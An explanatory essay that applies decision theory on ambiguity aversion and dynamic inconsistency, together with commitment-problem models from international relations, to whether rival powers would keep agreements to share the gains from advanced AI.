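# Ambiguity Aversion, Dynamic Inconsistency and the Durability of AI Settlements

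## What an AI settlement is and two ways it can break

An AI settlement is an agreement in which states or companies competing to develop artificial intelligence accept shares or transfers instead of racing for dominance. They sign largely because nobody yet knows who would win the race. The settlement is durable only if they still honour it once it is clear who is ahead.

A settlement's durability depends partly on how each party treats uncertainty. Many people dislike betting on unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Decision theorists have shown that ambiguity-averse people can reverse their ranking of two options after receiving news, even if they knew the news was coming. This reversal is called dynamic inconsistency. The question for AI settlements is whether an ambiguity-averse party that accepted a settlement for good reasons would abandon it after learning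 its own position.

### Two powers and one prize

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses deals that rivals can make only before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI drives very rapid further progress. In its worked example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. If they race, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take almost everything, and ends with 10,000 units while the other falls to 1. Each government thinks it has an even chance of winning. Both value resources by order of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000.

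The base-10 logarithm represents that attitude. Winning the race is then worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the race is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split guarantees each side 5,000 units, so each government strongly prefers it, though the expected number of units is practically the same either way.

The split is a fixed-share settlement, in which each side gets a guaranteed amount that doesn't depend on who would have won the race. The rivals could instead agree on a transfer settlement, in which the side that ends up ahead compensates the side that ends up behind. The two forms can in principle produce the same division, but a transfer requires the stronger side to compensate the weaker one when the stronger side is at its strongest.

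### Risk and ambiguity

Forethought assumes that both governments know the odds and agree on them. Uncertainty with known odds is called risk. A race towards a technology that nobody has built before is arguably better described as ambiguity, where the odds are unknown.

Urn A holds 100 balls, 50 red and 50 black. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but all anyone knows is that between 30 and 70 of them are red. A bet on a colour pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is that colour and nothing otherwise. Daniel Ellsberg proposed a similar comparison in 1961, with no information about the mix in the second urn. People typically do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability of drawing red from urn B can explain this. Someone who prefers red from A to red from B must think red has a chance below 0.5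 in urn B, and someone who also prefers black from A must think the same of black, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed an explanation that much of the later literature adopted. The person has too little information to settle on one probability distribution (a "prior") and so keeps a whole set of them, C, and values each option by the worst expected utility that any member of the set gives it:

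V(f) = min over p in C of Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s))

Here f is the option, s is a state of the world, p(s) is the probability of that state under one prior, and u is the utility of what f yields in that state. The person then picks the option with the highest V, which is why the rule is called "maxmin". For urn A the set contains one prior, and the bet on red is worth 0.5. For urn B the chance of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across the priors, so the bet is worth 0.3.

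A bet on black from urn B is also worth 0.3, because the worst prior for black is the one that puts red at 0.7. So the person assesses the two bets by different priors. Someone who holds both bets receives 1 for certain, although each bet alone is worth 0.3. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back also removes the ambiguity, because the chance of winning becomes exactly 0.5 whatever the urn contains. Combining options can cancel ambiguity, and an ambiguity-averse person will pay for that. Risk aversion is represented separately, by the curvature of u, and a person can be averse to risk but not ambiguity, or to ambiguity but not risk.

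Now suppose each government thinks its chance of winning the race lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the same range as urn B, instead of knowing that the odds are even. Each values the race at its own worst case, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and would accept about 16 guaranteed units instead of racing. At known even odds, it would have required 100. With these numbers, ambiguity aversion makes a settlement easier to sign. Whether it also makes a settlement easier to keep depends on how each government's worst case changes when news arrives.

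### What news does to a plan

The theory of choice over time needs five terms, which the table illustrates with a government watching its own position in the race.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set of priors | The probability distributions that a party regards as possible before any news | The government thinks its chance of finishing ahead is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Event | A collection of states of the world; news of the event means that the true state is one of them | "We are ahead at the end of the year" covers a narrow lead and a wide one |
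| Updating rule | A procedure for turning beliefs from before the news into beliefs after it | On learning that it has more computing power, the government moves its range from 0.3–0.7 to 0.5–0.8 |
| Dynamic consistency | Carrying out, when a foreseen contingency arrives, the plan judged best beforehand | The government thought it best to share even if ahead; it learns that it is ahead, and shares |
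| Consequentialism | Judging options after news only by outcomes that are still possible | Once it knows that it is ahead, the government ignores the compensation it would have received had it fallen behind |

A party with a single prior that updates by Bayes' rule automatically satisfies both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Ambiguity aversion removes this guarantee. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* describes a choice of two from three: full freedom in representing attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) similarly states that, without restrictions on the set of priors, any updating rule has to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Proposed rules include full Bayesian updating, which applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set, and maximum likelihood updating,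 which first discards every prior except those that gave the news the highest probability.

Dynamic consistency is a narrow requirement. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, test a plan only against alternatives that lead to the same consequences everywhere outside the event that has occurred. The principle also covers only contingencies that the party planned for. A government violates it by leaving a settlement after falling behind if it had foreseen falling behind and judged it best to stay in that case. Dropping the plan because of something it never considered is not a violation. Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that the supposed conflict between dynamic consistency and ambiguity aversion comes from a mistake about which contingencies people plan for. Suppose a government expected to receive either clear intelligence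 on who was ahead or no usable intelligence. Its original preference then covered both cases together. On Hill's account, a different preference after receiving the clear intelligence need not contradict the original one. Judging whether a signatory has been inconsistent therefore requires some knowledge of what it expected to learn, and when.

### Leaving because it pays, and leaving against one's own plan

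Suppose a country signs the even split. Two years later its laboratories pull ahead of its rivals', and its leaders become confident that they could take nearly everything. The country leaves the agreement because leaving gives it 10,000 units instead of the 5,000 it would get by staying. Forethought points out that the usual deterrents fail here, since sanctions and a damaged reputation mean little to a power beyond its rivals' reach.

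This country's preferences have not changed. On the day of signing, its leaders would already have preferred to leave if they turned out to be ahead and nobody could stop them. They promised to stay because the rival would not have signed otherwise. In an incentive break like this one, a party leaves because leaving is in its interest once it is ahead, as it would have planned from the start if nothing bound it. This behaviour is consistent over time and can happen without ambiguity.

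Another country signs a transfer settlement and sees three possible outcomes: a decisive lead, a fragile lead that the rival could still overturn, and falling behind. It puts the chance of a decisive lead at one in three, based on good data on chips and power supply, but has no idea how the remaining two in three divide between a fragile lead and falling behind. If it falls behind, it collects compensation, which is a good result. If it gets ahead, it gets a good result by staying in the settlement when the lead is fragile or by leaving when the lead is decisive. For simplicity, let every good result be worth 1 and every other result 0.

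At signing, "stay if ahead" ends well if the country's lead is fragile or if it falls behind, and the combined chance of those outcomes is known to be two in three. "Leave if ahead" ends well if the lead is decisive or if the country falls behind, and the combined chance of those could be as low as one in three. The country therefore plans to stay. Then it learns that it is ahead. Staying now ends well only if the lead is fragile, and the country has never been able to estimate the chance of that, which may be zero. If it applies Bayes' rule to each of its priors, leaving now has the better worst case, so it leaves. The example has the structure of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the standard case in this literature.

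This is a preference reversal, because the party leaves in a situation where its own best plan beforehand was to stay. A party with a single prior could not behave this way. The compensation for falling behind adds the same amount to both of its plans, so its choice depends on whether a fragile lead is more likely than a decisive one. Learning that it is ahead does not change which is more likely.

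The two departures may look identical from outside. They differ only in what the party had earlier planned to do in that contingency, and governments seldom publish such plans. The distinction still matters when drafting terms because the remedies differ. An incentive break calls for enforcement. Forethought considers several forms: keeping the two sides' growth balanced so that no single defection could be decisive, handing retaliation to AI systems that their owners cannot call off, and building a joint enforcement body. Changing the updating rule would not help this country, since no revision of its beliefs makes 5,000 units worth more than 10,000.

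A party prone to preference reversal would accept a binding device even if its rival never asked for one, because at signing it regards its later departure as a mistake. Siniscalchi calls this the value of commitment and shows that such a person may even pass up free information to preserve an earlier plan. In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) he analyses a related remedy, consistent planning, in which the person foresees the change of mind and chooses the best plan that he or she will actually carry out. The party could instead change how it updates its beliefs. Hanany and Klibanoff construct updating rules that keep the original plan optimal after the news, but these rules make beliefs depend on which options the party had and which it chose. Strong enough enforcement by others would also keep this party in the settlement, but it may take more resources than these remedies.

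Economists disagree about whether preference reversals can be rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational commits one to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. Siniscalchi replies that someone who still holds both preferences after reflection has made no error that an outsider can identify, and that the objection reflects only the critics' own taste for consistency. The dispute matters less for the durability of a settlement than for decision theory. A rival has to worry about a departure whether or not the departing government can justify it, so durability depends on how often people actually behave this way.

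### Two literatures that have not met

Decision theory and the writing on AI agreements have developed separately. Hill lists mechanism design, macroeconomics and climate economics among the fields where economists have applied ambiguity models. Models of AI competition have different origins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on a 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which competitors choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed and each has an equal chance of winning once the model averages over their capabilities. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a single parameter represents uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In Forethought's model, the two powers share one known probability.

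A limited search found no published model that gives the parties to an AI agreement a set of priors and follows them as news arrives about who is ahead, though one may exist. The examples here that combine ambiguity aversion with AI agreements are therefore constructed. The race at odds of 0.3 to 0.7 puts an urn's range into Forethought's published figures, and the country with three prospects is Ellsberg's problem with the colours renamed. The AI examples that follow also apply the theorists' rules to published numbers, and they are not evidence of how any actual government would behave.

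## Why expected-utility parties may break a settlement once one is ahead

In Forethought's US–China example, both governments update a shared estimate of the odds, so if the leader departs from the settlement, it can only be an incentive break. The example is detailed enough to work out when the leader would depart and how much each side would lose.

### What each side would accept instead of racing

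Let p be the chance that the United States wins the race, which leaves China with a chance of 1 − p. On the logarithmic scale winning is worth 4 and losing 0, so the race is worth 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a party considers exactly as good as the gamble. Undoing the logarithm gives:

CE(US) = 10^(4p)

CE(China) = 10^(4(1 − p))

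Both sides prefer any division that gives each of them more than its certainty equivalent. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received that minimum:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Chance that the US wins | US minimum | China's minimum | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 0.90 | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 | 60% |
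| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 | 9% |

At all of these odds there is a deal that both sides prefer, but an even split does not always qualify. The United States accepts 5,000 units only if log₁₀(5,000), about 3.70, is at least 4p, which holds up to p ≈ 0.925. By the same calculation, China accepts 5,000 units only if p is at least about 0.075, so an even split suits both sides between those two values. A government that is a twelve-to-one favourite would still settle for half, because the first 5,000 units are worth 3.70 to it and the second 5,000 add only 0.30.

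The 0.925 threshold depends on the assumption that the governments' utility is logarithmic in resources. If they valued resources by their square root, as in another Forethought example, the favourite would reject an even split once its chance of winning passed about 0.70. If they valued every unit equally, it would reject the split once its chance passed one half. The 0.925 threshold therefore illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict when a real government would leave.

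### Why waiting shrinks the gains from a deal

Forethought concludes that both sides should want to sign as early as possible, whatever the current odds. A Bayesian that expected its estimate p to be higher tomorrow would already have raised it today, so the expected value of tomorrow's p is today's p (p is a martingale). The surplus is a strictly concave function of p, since its second derivative, −16 (ln 10)² (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), is negative everywhere. A move towards even odds therefore adds less surplus than an equal move away from them removes, so on average the surplus falls as information arrives.

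Suppose the United States already has a chance of 0.8, which makes the surplus about 8,410 units. News will move the chance to either 0.65 or 0.95, with equal odds. The surplus then becomes 9,580 or 3,690, an average of about 6,630.

Delay destroys no resources here, since the two sides have 10,000 units to divide whenever they sign, but it does lose them the insurance of an early deal. Suppose they would split the surplus evenly whenever they signed. Signing today gives the United States about 5,790 units and China 4,210. Waiting gives the United States either 5,190 or 8,150 and China either 4,810 or 1,850. Because waiting raises the United States' average share to about 6,670, it has a reason to hold out, as Forethought notes. But both sides dislike the gamble, so waiting is worth only as much as a guaranteed 6,500 units to the United States and 2,980 to China. If China offers 6,750 today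 and keeps 3,250, both do better than by waiting.

### What the leader does after the news

The same arithmetic applies to an existing settlement. Suppose the two governments sign an even split at p = 0.5, knowing that intelligence due next year will move p to 0.95 or 0.05 with equal odds. When it signs, each side can calculate what different patterns of behaviour would be worth to it.

| After the news | Utility at signing | Equivalent guaranteed units |
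|---|---|---|
| Both sides honour the split | 3.70 | 5,000 |
| This side leaves if ahead, and the rival never leaves | 3.75 | 5,620 |
| This side never leaves, and the rival leaves if ahead | 1.95 | 89 |
| Whichever side is ahead leaves | 2.00 | 100 |
| The two sides never sign | 2.00 | 100 |

A side that leaves when ahead has a 0.95 chance of winning the race, which is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.80, while staying is worth 3.70. If its rival always stays, the plan to leave when ahead is worth 0.5 × 3.80 + 0.5 × 3.70 = 3.75 at signing. The rival's expected payoff is then 1.95, slightly less than if it had never signed, so it would refuse to sign if it foresaw this. If both sides leave when ahead, the settlement is worth exactly as much as no settlement.

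Both at signing and after learning that it is ahead, the United States prefers leaving to staying in the case where it is ahead, by 3.80 to 3.70. Its preferences are dynamically consistent, but the settlement still fails without enforcement. A binding treaty appeals to the United States at signing because it would also bind China. Binding only itself would lower its expected utility by 0.05 with no offsetting gain.

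Enforcement would have to close the gap between 3.80 and 3.70. At p = 0.95, a penalty of just over a fifth of the leaver's resources would be enough, provided it applied whether the leaver won or lost the race. If the leaver were certain to win, the penalty would have to take half. Forethought's proposed enforcement mechanisms would have to impose penalties of that size.

The settlement need not collapse, however. The leader will stay for about 6,310 units, and the weaker side would accept anything above 1.6. The weaker side could therefore raise the leader's share to slightly more than 6,310 and keep almost 3,690, which is much better than a race it would probably lose. The expected utility of a renegotiable settlement at signing depends on who sets the new terms. If the weaker side can hold the leader to its minimum, the expected utility is 3.68, almost as much as from a binding settlement.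 If they divide the surplus evenly, it is 3.59. If the leader can dictate terms, it is 2.10, barely more than with no deal.

Renegotiation protects the weaker side less as the news becomes more decisive. At p = 0.99, the weaker side can keep at most 880 units, and when the outcome is certain the leader has no reason to leave it anything. The new terms are also no more binding than the old ones, so a leader that accepts 6,310 units at p = 0.95 will want 9,120 if the next report raises p to 0.99.

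### The commitment problem

Political scientists have studied this difficulty mainly to explain wars. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argues that because war destroys lives and resources, there should be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to it. He asks why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which states cannot credibly promise to keep a deal because nobody will enforce it and at least one of them will have an incentive to break it.

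Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to keep the peace. In Fearon's commitment problems, the parties have no private information and their motives never change. The same is true of the two governments in Forethought's example.

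His model of preventive war adds a shift in power. State A has a chance p₁ of winning a war today and a higher chance p₂ from tomorrow onwards. Once A is stronger, it will demand the most that state B would accept instead of fighting, and it cannot commit today to demand less. The best A can do is to give B everything today. B compares that one good period, followed by a long run of poor ones, with the result of attacking now. It attacks if

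δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that states give to the next period relative to this one, and c_B is B's cost of war. B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. It need not expect A ever to attack.

Some deals are never proposed because no one could enforce them. Before the First World War, Austria and Germany feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to remove their reason to attack, but Fearon judges that such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". So if AI rivals never reach a settlement, they may still have seen something to gain from one.

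Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism underlies the different commitment problems that Fearon lists. To prevent an attack, a temporarily weak side has to promise its stronger rival a stream of future concessions. Once the weak side grows strong, it will want to renege, and its rival can foresee this. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to divide after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting. In Powell's simplest case, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and very patient states go to war if the expected shift in the chance of winning exceeds d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

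By Powell's formula, a shift from 0.50 to 0.95 would cause a war unless fighting destroyed at least 31% of the prize. The comparison is loose because his numbers are chances of winning a war and Forethought's are chances of winning a race. In Powell's case, everyone also knows beforehand which side will rise, whereas signatories at even odds do not. Neither signatory therefore has a reason to strike until early news begins to favour one of them.

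AI makes this problem unusually severe. States that lost ground in earlier power shifts could usually keep bargaining from a weaker position, but a decisive strategic advantage would by definition end the loser's ability to constrain the winner. A government that saw its rival approaching that point might attack the rival's data centres while it still could. It might have accepted the rival building the system first if it could have relied on receiving a share of the benefits.

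Fearon also argues that a rising state can avoid being attacked by handing over some of the sources of its new strength, and he interprets the compensation that great powers once allowed each other after territorial gains this way. In a transfer settlement, payment in computing power would therefore narrow the lead that makes leaving attractive, while payment in consumer goods would not.

Slantchev's lecture notes *The Causes of War* (2005) list "time inconsistency" as a reason for rational actors to fight, where Fearon lists commitment problems. The phrase sounds like dynamic inconsistency, but it refers to incentive breaks.

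### Whether repetition can replace a court

Rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes enforce an agreement themselves by threatening to stop cooperating. Fearon argues that this threat cannot help the gunslingers, because a betrayed gunslinger is dead and cannot retaliate. An AI race lies in between, because the rivals may interact many times before either can make a decisive move.

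*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models such a race. In each round, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most tasks, may arrive in any round, and the game ends when it does. If AGI arrives after acceleration, both countries also suffer a catastrophic loss. One way to sustain restraint is for both countries to keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently.

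The threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries are better off in the meantime when both show restraint than when both accelerate. A country that cheats then gives up many rounds of benefits for a small chance of winning early. If AGI is likely to arrive in each round, a cheater has few future benefits to lose, and the size of the first mover's advantage matters much more. Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of arrival but suggest that it might rise as the technology matures. If it did, the threat would weaken as the race neared its end. The threat also works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

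### What rivals learn about each other's capabilities

A leader's decision to leave a settlement depends partly on how dangerous the race would be. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model how that danger changes with what the rivals know.

Each of two states has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The better performer is more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how much a small lead matters. The winner then deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning and deploying safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and losing to a rival that deploys safely is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the states.

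Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows any capabilities, each knows only its own, and both know both. Making capabilities public can raise or lower risk. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has room to be careful. States that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. When even the smallest lead guarantees victory, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity (η), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance that deployment ends in disaster. A gap of 0.45 raises the safety level to 0.5, and a gap of 0.9 or more makes the race entirely safe.

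Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high, meaning that small leads matter a great deal. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the ranking switches at a decisiveness of about 6. States that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which publicly demonstrated a capability close to America's, and the United States rushed to put up its own satellite within four months. In the missile race of the same period, Soviet capabilities were secret, and the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by the time it discovered the mistake in 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's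 4. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they are weak evidence that the model would predict other races.

Forethought's model doesn't include a settlement, but it describes the race a leader would face after leaving one. That race carries no risk of accidents. Suppose instead that leaving the settlement brings some chance of a disaster that reduces both sides to 1 unit, and that staying avoids it. At p = 0.95, the race is then worth 3.80 times the chance of avoiding disaster, so the leader prefers the even split if the risk exceeds about 2.7%. Even a side certain to win would stay if the risk exceeded 7.5%. The 15% risk of catastrophe in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is above both thresholds. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that restraint becomes stable without outside enforcement when the shared risk outweighs what a country could gain by accelerating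 alone.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, this danger is greatest when the rivals are close and disappears when one of them is far ahead. Public information showing that the rivals are nearly level would give both a strong reason to stay in the settlement. Information showing a wide gap would make a race safer and remove the leader's fear of starting one. The settlement would then depend entirely on enforcement or renegotiation, at the moment when the leader would demand the most to stay in it.

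## How news reverses the plan of an ambiguity-averse party

Unlike the leader in Forethought's example, an ambiguity-averse party can leave a settlement it had planned to keep. Hanany and Klibanoff show how this happens with a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which is easy to recast as a settlement.

### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red and yellow in unknown proportions. A person can win a prize of 1 by betting on black or on red, and typically chooses black, which has a known chance of 1/3. Now suppose both bets also pay 1 if the ball is yellow. The typical person switches to red, because "red or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3, while the chance of "black or yellow" is unknown.

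In the two-stage version, the person learns whether the ball is yellow before betting on black or red. If it is yellow, both bets pay the same amount, so the choice matters only if the ball is black or red. Being able to wait for the news therefore gives the person no new reason to prefer either colour. Hanany and Klibanoff represent the person's beliefs by a set of priors in which black has probability 1/3, red has any probability from 1/4 to 5/12, and yellow has the remaining probability.

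### The urn as a transfer settlement

The example below uses Hanany and Klibanoff's numbers but relabels their colors as AI outcomes. Black means our side gets ahead, red means the rival gets ahead, and yellow means a stalemate. A government knows its own laboratories well enough to put its chance of getting ahead at exactly 1/3. It knows less about its rival, whose chance could be anything from 1/4 to 5/12.

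The rival proposes a transfer settlement, under which whichever side gets ahead compensates the other. The government then gets a poor result, worth 0, if it is ahead and a good result, worth 1, if the rival is. Without the settlement, these values are reversed. A stalemate triggers no transfer, so it has the same value with or without the settlement. That value is 1 if the stalemate leaves the government secure and 0 if it follows a ruinous race.

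| Option | Our side ahead (1/3) | Rival ahead (1/4 to 5/12) | Stalemate (the rest) | Worst case at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement, good stalemate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No settlement, good stalemate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7/12 |
| Settlement, bad stalemate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| No settlement, bad stalemate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Let r be the probability that the rival gets ahead. If a stalemate would be good, the settlement is worth r + (2/3 − r) = 2/3 under every prior. Racing without a settlement is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − r) = 1 − r, which falls to 7/12 in the worst case, where r is 5/12, so the government signs. If a stalemate would be bad, the settlement is worth only r, which could be as low as 1/4, while racing is worth a known 1/3, so the government refuses.

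### The news

Monitors now report that one side has got ahead, but they cannot tell which. A stalemate is no longer possible. Staying in the settlement gives a payoff of 0 if the government is ahead and 1 if the rival is, and racing gives the reverse. The remaining choice is the same whether a stalemate would have been good or bad.

A government that considers only what is still possible must therefore choose the same option whether it had expected a stalemate to be good or bad, although it had planned to choose differently in the two cases. If it now prefers racing, it abandons the settlement it signed when it expected a stalemate to be good. If it now prefers the settlement, it abandons its plan to stay out when it expected a stalemate to be bad. Only the first reversal endangers an existing settlement, because in the second the government just joins late. Under full Bayesian updating,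 the government now prefers racing, which it values at 4/9, to the settlement, which it values at 3/7.

The government could still carry out both plans if the news left it exactly indifferent. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option, which corresponds here to a fixed-share settlement that pays the government 19/36 whichever side gets ahead and leaves the value of a stalemate unchanged. At signing, this option is worth about 0.65 with a good stalemate and 0.31 with a bad one. Both values are slightly below the government's best option, so its plans do not change. After the news, the government will stay in the transfer settlement only if every prior it still holds gives the rival at least a 19/36 chance of being the side ahead, and it will stick to racing only if every prior gives its own side at least that chance. The two chances add up to 1 and 19/36 is more than half,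 so no single set of beliefs can support both plans.

### Why the settlement loses its appeal

With a single prior, the value of a stalemate would cancel out of the comparison between settling and racing, but it does not cancel when the party compares worst cases. Changing that value from 0 to 1 raises the settlement's worst case by 5/12, from 1/4 to 2/3, but raises racing's worst case by only 1/4, from 1/3 to 7/12.

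The plan reverses because the settlement ends well for the government in two states, a rival lead and a stalemate, whose separate chances are unknown but whose combined chance is known. A lower chance of a rival lead means a higher chance of a stalemate, so the two states hedge each other. Once the monitors rule out a stalemate, the hedge is gone, and the settlement ends well only if the rival is ahead. If the government applies Bayes' rule to each prior, the chance that the rival is ahead is between 3/7 and 5/9. The government's own chance of being ahead, which it knew to be 1/3 before the news, now ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. The monitors' report was accurate, but it left the government less sure of the odds that matter for its choice.

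With the payoffs in this example, the government's two plans conflict whenever its known chance of getting ahead lies strictly between the lowest and highest chances it gives its rival. If it instead put its own chance at 1/5 and the rival's at 1/4 to 5/12, it would sign the settlement regardless of what a stalemate was worth, and it would still prefer the settlement after the news.

The payoffs matter more. In the urn, the government loses as much by paying compensation as it gains by receiving it. In Forethought's example, which uses logarithmic utility, an even split leaves the winner of the race only 0.30 worse off and the loser 3.70 better off. At the urn's odds, the even split is then better than racing under every prior, both before and after the monitors' report. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach 2022) cites a 2008 proof that full Bayesian updating is equivalent to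 dynamic consistency for comparisons on which all the priors agree. This kind of reversal therefore threatens settlements that leave a party close to indifferent between settling and racing. A rival with enough bargaining power to dictate terms would offer such a settlement.

The news also has to leave some of the odds unknown. If the monitors could say which side was ahead, a government that learned it was ahead would leave, but that would be an incentive break rather than a reversal caused by ambiguity aversion.

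### The conditions that exclude ambiguity aversion

The urn choices violate a rule that Leonard Savage included in his 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty. According to this rule, if two options give the same result whenever some event fails to occur, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. Write fEh for the option that gives the result of f if event E occurs and the result of h if it does not. Savage's postulate, known as P2, requires that for all options f, g, h and k:

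fEh is at least as good as gEh exactly when fEk is at least as good as gEk

Here E is the event that one side gets ahead, f is the settlement, g is racing, h is a good stalemate and k is a bad one. The government prefers f to g when the outcome without E is h, but prefers g to f when it is k, so it violates P2.

Many writers call P2 the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used that name for the informal idea that motivated the formal postulate: someone who would choose an option on learning that E had occurred, and also on learning that it had not, should choose it without knowing whether E occurred. P2 itself does not mention learning. Dynamic consistency and consequentialism link it to behaviour after news, as the settlement example shows.

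| Comparison of the settlement with racing | Why the ranking matches the line above |
|---|---|
| Before the news, with a good stalemate possible | Starting point |
| After the news, when a stalemate would have been good | Dynamic consistency |
| After the news, when a stalemate would have been bad | Consequentialism |
| Before the news, with a bad stalemate possible | Dynamic consistency |

P2 requires the ranking in the last line to match the ranking in the first, and the government's choices violate this requirement. The argument uses a stronger form of dynamic consistency than Hanany and Klibanoff's, which requires only that the party still favor the plan it chose. Here, the party must keep its ranking of any two plans that differ only if one side gets ahead. The argument also assumes that the government expected exactly this news, and it assumes reduction, which means that a party values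 a plan only by its result in each state and doesn't care whether news arrives along the way. A party that meets these conditions for every event satisfies P2 in full and so cannot make both of the typical urn choices.

Siniscalchi shows that the converse also holds. In his framework, which assumes consequentialism, a party is dynamically consistent exactly when it satisfies P2 and updates by Bayes' rule. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together without assuming P2.

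Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian*, keep Savage's other axioms before and after the news, and let choices after the news depend on what the original plan would have paid in states that are no longer possible. Even with this departure from consequentialism, strong dynamic consistency forces the party to bet as if it had a single probability for each event. Such a party need not maximise expected utility, but it cannot be ambiguity-averse in Ellsberg's sense. Hanany and Klibanoff avoid this result by using their weaker form of dynamic consistency and letting the party's beliefs after the news depend on which options it had.

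### What a party has to give up

A government that gives up dynamic consistency leaves the settlement against its own plan. If it is naive, meaning that it doesn't foresee this, it can end up worse off in every case than if it had never signed. Suppose it pays 0.01 to sign when a stalemate would be good, and another 0.01 to leave when the monitors report that one side is ahead. With full Bayesian updating, each payment seems worthwhile to the government at the time. It ends up with 0.98 if it is ahead, −0.02 if the rival is, and 0.99 if there is a stalemate. If it had never signed, it would have had 1, 0 and 1. Siniscalchi accepts that naive parties can make such dominated choices and therefore doesn't regard naivety as rational. A party that uses consistent planning avoids them because it foresees its change of mind.

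If the government gave up consequentialism, it could carry out both plans. After the monitors' report, it would stay in the settlement if a stalemate would have been good and race if a stalemate would have been bad. Its decision would depend on the value of an outcome that can no longer happen, which a newly elected government might find hard to justify.

Critics of ambiguity models give an example of how strange this can look. A person may pay a fee to increase the prize for a yellow ball, and will later bet on black or red if the ball is not yellow. Her best plan is to pay the fee and then bet on red if the fee is low, and to keep the money and bet on black if it is high. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, the fee can no longer benefit her, but whether she paid it still determines how she bets. Siniscalchi replies that such dependence on context is the whole purpose of giving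 up consequentialism. He worries instead that the same information can leave a person facing more ambiguity in one problem than in another.

Which principle to give up depends partly on what the theory is for. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* that standard methods for finding the best plan over time require dynamic consistency. They also note that policymakers, in health care for example, may have to give up consequentialism if they care about how a decision came about as well as its outcome.

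The government could keep both principles by accepting limits on its beliefs. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the principles are compatible if news arrives in a fixed sequence and the set of priors has a structure that fits that sequence. A government with such beliefs would have no conflict between its plans, but it could not value the settlement for its known 2/3 chance of a good result, which made signing attractive.

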